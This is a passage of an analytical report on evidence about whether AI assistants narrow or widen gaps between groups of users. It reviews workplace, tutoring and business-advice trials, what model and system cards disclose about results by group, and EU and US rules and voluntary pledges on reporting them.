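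### When weaker workers catch up

The best evidence that AI narrows gaps in outcomes comes from a workplace, where employers already record performance. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who gave technical support to customers of a large software company. During chats, a tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies that they could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet.

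Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, from about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The study measured skill by workers' speed, success and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. New workers also gained more than experienced ones. After two months with the tool, they did as well as people who had worked there for more than six months without it.

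The productivity gap narrowed mostly because the weaker workers improved, but the quality gap narrowed partly because the top workers resolved slightly fewer of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the AI's suggestions may have distracted the top workers, or that sending an adequate reply may have been easier than writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

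Managers decided who got the tool first, so the comparison wasn't fully random. An earlier pilot that assigned about 50 workers by lottery gave similar results, but the researchers had to compare those who got the tool with everyone who didn't. They also checked whether the weakest workers were just recovering from a bad month. If so, the top workers' output should have fallen at the same time, but it didn't.

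Some of the improvement appears to last without the tool. During outages, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. The tool also improved workers' English, particularly outside the United States. This finding is the closest to the language gaps that matter to ordinary users.

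Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four earlier experiments with similar results, on programming, professional writing, management consulting and a law school exam. In each, people with less skill gained the most. But this evidence is far from showing equal access to expertise. The participants in the law experiment were law students, not people with a legal problem. In the customer-support study, too, the workers had all been hired for the same job, and "less skilled" meant ranked lower among them, not less educated or poorer.

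### Tutoring in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether AI helps people who have little access to expertise. This World Bank trial took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City in 2024. Over six weeks, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs at a computer while teachers supervised. Interested pupils entered a lottery for places, and those who were not selected had only their normal lessons.

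Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which mostly tested material the sessions had not covered.

Whether the gaps between pupils narrowed depends on which gap one looks at:

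- Girls gained more than boys, and they had started behind.
- Pupils with higher marks before the trial gained more than pupils with lower marks.
- Pupils from better-off homes gained more than pupils from poorer ones.

Pupils at every level of income and prior attainment benefited, but the program left poorer pupils further behind their better-off classmates. Such a result would count against the British government's promise to close the attainment gap with AI tutors.

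The finding about girls is the least secure. De Simone and colleagues warn that it seems to reflect the inclusion of a girls' school that had been doing worse than the others. The overall result also depends heavily on the largest school. When the researchers left it out, the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and AI, fell from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16 and was significant only at the 10% level. They attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain without systematically lowering it.

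Many pupils also missed the final test. Only 64% of those with a place and 50% of those without one took it. The estimated effect stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for this in two ways, but such adjustments give less assurance about differences between subgroups.

The trial compared the whole program to no extra teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours or the teachers' attention. De Simone and colleagues think these are unlikely to explain all of it, because tutoring in large groups usually has little effect. They recommend a further trial that includes tutoring by teachers without the technology.

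### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that the gap between stronger and weaker business owners widened because the weaker ones did worse. In 2023 they randomly gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half an online business training guide. They then surveyed all the owners about their sales and profits over several months.

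On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But it reduced revenue and profit by nearly 10% among businesses that had been performing below the median, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%.

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the gain to stronger ones. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues found that the harm and the difference between the two groups were significant at the 5% level, but the gain was significant only at the 10% level. They found no significant difference in the adviser's effect between men and women. An evaluation that reported only the average effect, or only a breakdown by sex, would not have shown the harm to weaker businesses.

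MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, which mixed generic tips with ideas suited to the business. The weaker owners more often followed the generic tips, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which could cost more than they brought in. Stronger owners made more specific changes. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and another owner sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

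A test of answer quality would therefore have shown almost no gap between these two groups, although the same answers made one of them poorer. This result runs counter to the earlier argument that a mediocre answer is valuable to someone who has no expert. Many of these owners presumably had no business adviser, yet the weaker half would have been better off with the training guide.

A lack of schooling or of experience with AI also does not easily explain the result. Just over half of the owners had completed college, and only 10% had never started it. The researchers report in their article that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, but in the study's appendix they report that 36% were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. These figures conflict, but the adviser's effect did not differ significantly between frequent users of ChatGPT and the rest.

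### What might reconcile the results

The three studies of outcomes differ in what they asked of users and how much help they provided:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | De Simone and colleagues | Otis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Workers who didn't yet have the tool | Normal lessons only | Online training guide |
| Who gained most | Less skilled and newer workers | Girls, higher-attaining pupils and better-off pupils | Owners of stronger businesses |
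| Effect on the gap | Narrowed | Narrowed by sex; widened by attainment and income | Widened |
| What users had to decide | Whether to send a suggested reply | How to work through a set lesson | Which advice to act on |
| Human support | Training and managers | Teachers in the room | A brief introduction |

The structure of the task probably explains much of the difference. A support worker gets a suggestion for one message and can usually tell soon whether it solved the customer's problem. The company also trained the system on its best workers' conversations, and the system might make no suggestion when it had too little data on a problem. Weaker workers could therefore gain by following its suggestions, even if they couldn't have written such replies themselves. A business owner gets many suggestions, some of them harmful, and may wait months to find out which ones.

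Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%, and each owner follows one. On average, an owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6%, while one who does so only 30% of the time loses 4%. If every suggestion raised profits by 10%, both would gain 10% regardless of their judgment.

Otis and colleagues favor this explanation, and according to Columbia Business School's account of the study, owners also needed to know how to put the advice into practice. But the experiment randomized access to the adviser, not the owners' judgment. Weaker owners might have cut prices because they couldn't afford gaming accessories or were more desperate for customers. Better judgment would not help much if the problem was a lack of money.

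People may need to know a subject to recognize bad advice, but even experts don't always recognize it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. In the customer-support study, the top workers followed more and more of the tool's suggestions even though their quality was slipping.

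In Bean and colleagues' trial, the first loss of information happened before people had any advice to judge, so poor judgment can't explain that loss either. An assistant could reduce it by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor does. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly suggests giving an adviser more information about the user's business so that it can filter out generic tips. Both changes would shift some work from the user to the assistant, and weaker users would presumably gain more from them.

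Training and human support may matter for similar reasons. Many of the poorer pupils in Nigeria had rarely or never used a computer before the sessions, and the first few days had little or no measurable effect on anyone's learning. Pupils with better marks also attended more often, and each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between pupils might therefore widen less if schools taught basic computer skills first and helped weaker pupils attend.

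The teachers also kept pupils from just asking for answers. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Türkiye in which AI improved mathematics results but could harm learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, and results were better when the system's instructions discouraged this. The stronger pupils in Nigeria still gained more, even with teachers in the room, so human support may help everyone without narrowing the gap.

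Someone who asks ChatGPT about a chest pain or an eviction notice is in some ways more like the Kenyan owners than the support workers. The problem is often vague, the answer may contain several suggestions, and no teacher or manager is watching. The customer-support result is therefore weak evidence that consumer assistants narrow gaps in health or law. This doesn't mean that assistants widen those gaps, since newer models may give fewer bad suggestions and ask better questions. A trial could test this by giving some people an assistant alone, some an assistant and a nurse or legal adviser to call, and some neither. It would need enough people in each education group to compare how their problems turned out.

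## What model cards and system cards disclose

Developers could supply much of the missing evidence, because they test each major model before release and describe the tests in a model card or system card. "Model Cards for Model Reporting," the paper that proposed model cards, made results for different groups of people central to the format. Today's cards are far longer but contain few such results.

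### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every machine-learning model they release. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The factors include groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and conditions such as lighting.

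In a model card's section on factors, a developer has to list everything that could foreseeably change the model's performance, list what it tested, and explain any difference. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to name schooling, dialect and language as foreseeable factors for ChatGPT, since researchers have published evidence on all three, and explain any that it left out of its results.

Mitchell and colleagues used examples from other industries to argue for reporting results by group. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women.

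"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups. Its example is a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim, reasoning that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were White secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

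The main example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card gives four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, by age, by gender and by the two combined. When the program classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. The card also includes a warning that the photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so the program's performance by either was unknown.

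A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can report its errors on one page. People ask an AI assistant about health, housing and many other subjects, so no developer could test every subject for every group of users. But a developer could test the subjects and groups it makes claims about.

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that a standard format could soon prevent misleading results.

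### Current cards

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026 and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July. The second is roughly 80 pages long, and about one page covers the evaluation of bias. The table compares the smile detector's card with tests from these two cards and from Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model and test | User groups | Measure | Uncertainty | What the developer tested |
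|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detector | Age and gender, separately and combined | Four error rates | 95% confidence intervals | Model |
| GPT-5.5, fairness | Male and female names | Difference in harmful stereotyping | Mentioned, but no interval printed | Model, offline |
| GPT-5.6, fairness | Male and female names | Difference in harmful stereotyping, in a chart | No figures in the text | Model |
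| GPT-5.6, health | None | Physicians' grading criteria | None in the table of scores | Model |
| Claude Fable 5.1, languages | 42 languages, in one average | Exam questions answered correctly | Single run | Model |

Neither of OpenAI's cards has a section on how well the models perform in different languages. Both have a footnote linking to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports, but the list doesn't measure quality. Anthropic's September average is more informative, but less so than the scores for individual languages in its February card.

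The tests in the table also don't measure the product people use. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 card that it ran its tests offline unless it states otherwise, so the results may not match what someone gets from ChatGPT with its memory, web search and safeguards.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested for banned content under conditions closer to real use. It had GPT-5.6 Sol generate a new final reply for past ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the replies. From these labels, it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The method excludes conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Because it keeps people's own wording, OpenAI could also use it to compare the quality of answers in English and Spanish, or for long and short messages, but the card reports only overall rates of banned content and misbehavior.

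Google and Meta have disclosed less than OpenAI and Anthropic about risks, a category that includes bias. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for publishing risk evaluations when they released their flagship models, but Google did not for Gemini 2.5, nor did Meta for Llama 4. Either company's documents may still include some results by group, and both companies have since released newer models.

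### How OpenAI tests fairness to users

The fairness test in OpenAI's cards comes from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). "First-person" fairness is fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the chatbot is assessing, such as a job applicant. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because its memory feature had stored it.

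The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and had a model answer each one several times, as if users with different names had sent it. They chose names typical of men or women, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. Their main dataset held 1.1 million English messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same message. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom. The researchers hid which answer belonged to which name, because GPT-4o had labeled nearly any difference harmful when that information was included. They also presented each pair in both orders, since a model may be biased toward whichever answer comes first.

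Answers vary by chance even when the name stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that matched it. One message asked for simple projects for "ECE," which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The two cancel out and the score is zero, which is correct because the name made no difference.

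Using a model as the judge also protected privacy, because people had to read fewer private chats. Software first removed identifying details, and the researchers published only totals and generic descriptions. They took the examples they printed or showed to human raters from two public collections of chats. Outsiders can apply the method to other chats but can't repeat the analysis on the private data.

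For the five newer models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random chats and below 1% on every task. Requests for stories produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. For GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written.

The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. Human raters' judgments correlated closely with GPT-4o's on gender (0.86), less closely on Black versus White names (0.67), and weakly on Hispanic versus White names (0.34).

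OpenAI's 2026 cards use a narrower version. It has just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI picked because GPT-4o mini's answers to them were often biased, and it compares only male and female names. OpenAI divides the result by ten, apparently because it considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. Lower scores are better:

| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
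| 0.0128 | 0.0100 | 0.0088 | 0.0112 |

GPT-5.5's score is 27% worse than GPT-5.4's. The difference may be noise, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's score falls within GPT-5.4's confidence interval, but OpenAI doesn't publish the interval. If the score is a rate, GPT-5.5's is about 1.1%, more than ten times the 2024 ceiling for random chats. This is probably because dividing by ten doesn't fully adjust for how hard the prompts are, not because ChatGPT has become more prejudiced.

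Later results are harder to find. The GPT-5.6 card shows results for this test only in a chart, with no scores in the text, and cites the wrong figure number for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model has no fairness score among its seven main points and refers readers to the full system card for more. The only demographic group in the overview is users under 18, for whom OpenAI reports that Astra applies age limits more consistently.

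### Why few stereotypes don't mean equal accuracy

An assistant could score perfectly on this test and still give some people worse answers. Suppose it tells 95% of users named Brian the right dose of a medicine, but only 85% of users named Ashley. The test wouldn't count these mistakes, because a wrong dose isn't a gender stereotype. Conversely, recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name may count as a stereotype even if the restaurant is excellent.

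Eloundou and colleagues examined answer quality separately. They had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. This is more useful evidence for judging claims of equal access than the rate of stereotypes. But the test covered a 2024 model, GPT-4o may have overlooked mistakes it would have made itself, and the fairness sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards don't include a newer version of the test.

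The same study found a possible difference in style. GPT-4o rated the language of the answer to the female name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human ratings of simplicity agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's, and Eloundou and colleagues treat this analysis as a proof of concept.

Names also reveal little about many of the people equal-access claims are about. A first name doesn't show whether someone left school at sixteen or lives an hour from a hospital. The test keeps the wording of each message fixed, so it can't detect worse answers to people who write differently or ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues' evidence of bias against people with limited English. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, names produced far fewer differences between groups than stated identities did, so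 a good result with names is weak evidence that users will be treated equally when other signals reveal their group.

### Health scores and who they cover

OpenAI's health claims rest largely on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication and whether the model tells people to seek care when they should. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests the kinds of tasks that clinicians do. Longer answers tend to meet more of the criteria, so OpenAI now lowers the scores of answers above 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. These are the scores out of 100 in the GPT-5.6 card:

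| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 46.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 63.1 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Average length of HealthBench answers, in characters | 2,904 | 2,313 | 1,764 |

The large gains are on the clinicians' test. On the general test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5.5 only after the adjustment for length. OpenAI believes that differences between leading models on the general test are close to being mostly noise, which is plausible. Still, progress on clinicians' tasks is indirect evidence about the help patients get at home.

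The scores also give a rough idea of the gap in July between free users, who got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users, who got GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 Instant scored about the same as GPT-5.5, as OpenAI's comparisons suggest, the paying users' model scored almost nine points higher on the clinicians' test but only half a point higher on the general one.

The cards report HealthBench scores for each model but don't break them down by group of users. They give no separate score for conversations in Hindi, poorly spelled questions or people without a doctor. The adjustment for length makes this omission more important, because a shorter answer may leave out a warning sign that someone without a doctor won't hear about from anyone else.

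OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) presents evidence from real use, where automated monitors check ChatGPT's health answers for possible factual problems. In June, OpenAI reported that the proportion of answers with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the starting or final rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, either final rate would leave millions of flagged answers.

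The figure isn't broken down by user group either, so one group could have seen no improvement despite the large overall fall. Suppose a group sends 5% of the messages and starts with the same rate of problems as everyone else. If its rate doesn't change and everyone else's falls by 75%, the overall rate still falls by 71%.

The size of an improvement also depends on what the tester counts. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each answer. This improvement is much smaller than the 71% figure, but the results don't conflict, because the 71% figure covers different conversations and probably different models.

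OpenAI also had physicians compare ChatGPT's answers with answers that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher and found that it less often failed to adapt its advice to local healthcare. Such failures should matter most to people in places with few services, but OpenAI doesn't report the results by location.

It may already have the data to do so. In January it sorted health messages by whether they came from a hospital desert, and by June it was using monitors to check health answers for factual problems. If it applied the monitors to the answers people in hospital deserts receive, it could report whether they get more wrong answers than people elsewhere. Its physicians would have to check that the monitors are equally reliable for both groups. The 260 physicians who advise it work in 49 languages, so a similar comparison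 by language looks feasible.

### What companies withhold, and why

The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, across 13 companies. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Meta had scored 60 a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall comes from a tougher test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

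Companies disclosed the least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. None gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model, which makes claims about use hard to check. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high exam score, in English or Yoruba, comes from training on those questions.

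The index's indicators include usage by country and the mix of languages in the training data, but none covers whether a company reports performance separately for different groups of users. A company could in principle score 100 without publishing any performance gaps between groups. The highest score in the index's history is IBM's 95.

Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Publishing a model's risks could also expose a company to claims from people the model harms. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer,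 and another said its team was too busy.

Customers also influence how much a company discloses. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have reason to ask for documentation. Someone asking ChatGPT about chest pain has no bargaining power to demand it and is unlikely to read an 80-page card.

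Most of these reasons are weak grounds for withholding results by group. A table of accuracy by language reveals nothing about copyrighted books or computing power. Privacy is a fair objection to sorting real users by ethnicity or schooling, but a translated exam involves no users. Effort is not much of an obstacle when a company has already calculated the figures, as Anthropic has for 42 languages. The fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss, because a company that publishes a performance gap gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue over it, and it can avoid creating that evidence by never measuring the gap.

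## Laws and pledges that call for results by group

Several laws in Europe and the United States call for performance results by group, or at least a check for discrimination. But lawmakers wrote them mainly for software that judges people or that professionals use, so they mostly leave out assistants that people consult on their own.

| Instrument | Who has to tell whom | What about groups | Status on December 5, 2026 |
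|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider tells organizations that use the system, and keeps a file for regulators | Performance for the people the system is used on | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer tells the EU's AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Nothing specific | In force |
| HTI-1 (U.S. health records) | Software developer tells hospitals and clinics | Fairness of predictive tools | Ends December 28, 2026 |
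| FDA guidance on AI devices | Manufacturer tells the FDA | Results by sex, age, race and similar traits | Recommendations only |
| Section 1557 (U.S. health care) | No reporting; healthcare providers must look for discrimination | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the public | A list of supported languages | In force |
| New Delhi commitments | Companies publish usage data and test more languages | Languages and cultures | Voluntary |

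### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It requires results by group only for systems that it classifies as high-risk (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Under Article 13(3)(b) of the EU AI Act, the instructions that a provider gives to organizations using its system must state, "when appropriate," how well the system performs for specific people or groups "on which the system is intended to be used." Under Annex IV, the technical file that the provider keeps for regulators must give the accuracy for those groups as well as the overall accuracy. Neither provision lists the groups, so a provider could report results by age and argue that schooling or dialect isn't relevant.

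The words "on which" suit software that ranks job applicants, where the employer uses the system and the applicant is affected by the result. With an assistant, the user is usually also the person affected. Someone who uses an assistant for personal, non-professional purposes also wouldn't receive the instructions, because Article 13 addresses them to "deployers," and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes such users. A hospital would be entitled to the figures, but a patient using the same system at home would not. Providers of some high-risk systems must also file their instructions in a public database, but not for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

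A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding on loans. An AI tutor probably counts if schools use it to assess what pupils have learned and choose what they study next. Legal software counts if a court uses it to research or apply the law, but not if a tenant uses it to answer an eviction notice.

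None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, by sixteen months for the Annex III list and by a year for regulated products. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI medical devices stay under the high-risk rules because the final compromise left out a plan to move them to a different part of the Act.

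The main official reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management. The Omnibus also clarifies the grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, a system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly. Developers of assistants replace the underlying model every few months, so their systems may not keep it for long.

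The Omnibus also made it easier to test for gaps. European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, with strict safeguards and only where necessary. Developers now have a weaker excuse for not testing a general assistant by ethnicity or disability, though they still have no duty to do so. Tests by age, language or schooling never needed this permission, because data-protection law doesn't class those traits as sensitive.

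### General-purpose models in the European Union

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Developers have to document how they trained and tested a model, and give the AI Office that documentation if it asks. They also have to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties requires separate scores for different groups of users.

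Developers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how. Every developer that signs its safety chapter has to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories should also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could in principle decide that much worse answers in Somali are such a risk, but the code doesn't require it to. The code matters all the more because the Commission had not requested formal standards for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

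European law on large online platforms may prove more useful. If an assistant qualifies as a very large search engine or platform, or is built into one, the AI Office starts from the risk assessments and independent audits that platform law already requires. Those assessments have to consider discrimination and public health, so an auditor would have good reason to ask how accurate the assistant is in each language, although platform law doesn't prescribe that measure either.

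### American rules for health care

The closest thing to a mandatory table of results by group in the United States is a rule for health-record software, and the rule has three weeks left in effect. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Its HTI-1 rule set new requirements for "decision support interventions," which are tools that help clinicians make decisions (ONC, 2024).

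Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, such as who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They also include measures of validity and fairness, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. But ONC let developers choose the measure of fairness and mark results on data from elsewhere as unavailable. A hospital choosing between two sepsis alerts might therefore get figures it couldn't compare.

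ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes as a significant retreat. It still dropped the requirement for the 31 facts, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

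ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, but neither is a full replacement. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI devices test them on relevant subgroups, such as patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities, and submit the results when they apply for authorization. It also suggests including a model card in the device's labeling. These recommendations are good, but they aren't binding and apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review.

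The nondiscrimination rule comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, hospitals and other covered providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but they don't have to report any results. They could also miss a tool that doesn't use any of these inputs but handles misspelled messages badly, although the general ban would still apply if this amounted to discrimination. A hospital that wants to check its tools will soon have to negotiate with the vendor for the information that HTI-1 guaranteed.

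The same regulation requires a qualified human translator to review a provider's machine translation of any text that is critical to a patient's rights or care. This protects a Spanish-speaking patient even if nobody has measured how much worse the software is in Spanish.

### State laws about other risks

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and legislators have since postponed and revised it. The 2024 version covered systems that help make important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, health care and legal services. It required developers to tell the companies using such a system how they had evaluated it for discrimination. But it exempted chatbots that only provide information and answer questions, if their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. The law would probably have exempted a chatbot that gave Black tenants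 worse legal advice, even though it covered software that rejected their rental applications.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet this law and similar ones, covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

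California's SB 53 has one requirement related to language: when developers release a new frontier model, they must list the languages it supports. They don't have to show how well the model works in those languages, which may be why OpenAI's recent system cards link to a list of languages without any information on how good ChatGPT is in each.

### What companies pledged in New Delhi

Companies have promised more about languages than these laws require. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

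*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes two voluntary commitments by AI companies. The first is to publish anonymized, aggregated information on how people use their systems. The second is to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

The usage commitment is mostly about the economy. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, its purpose is to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation." A company could fulfill the commitment without revealing whether people with little schooling use its assistant, or what they use it for.

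The language commitment is closer to what is needed to check equal-access claims, but it is loose. Signatories remain free to choose their tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. In Nolan's summary, companies commit to publishing their usage data but only to strengthening their language tests, so a company could run those tests in private and still meet the commitment. Bhatia and colleagues, who called the commitment "a massive step forward," want companies to publish detailed results periodically so that it doesn't become a box-checking exercise.

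In a July 2026 account of its work toward the New Delhi commitments, Anthropic listed its Economic Index, a series of six reports on how people use Claude. The first report came out in February 2025, a year before the summit, so the company had started this work without the pledge. Anthropic also says that it publishes multilingual results in its system cards and increasingly tests with prompts that native speakers write and judge. Such prompts would fix a weakness of translated exams, but the account doesn't name the languages or give any scores.

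Since the summit, however, Anthropic has replaced the scores for individual languages in its system cards with averages, and OpenAI's April and July cards don't report performance by language. OpenAI may have tested more languages without reporting it, which the pledge, as Nolan describes it, would allow.

Earlier pledges had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on a promise to protect their models from theft. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had kept its security measures secret.

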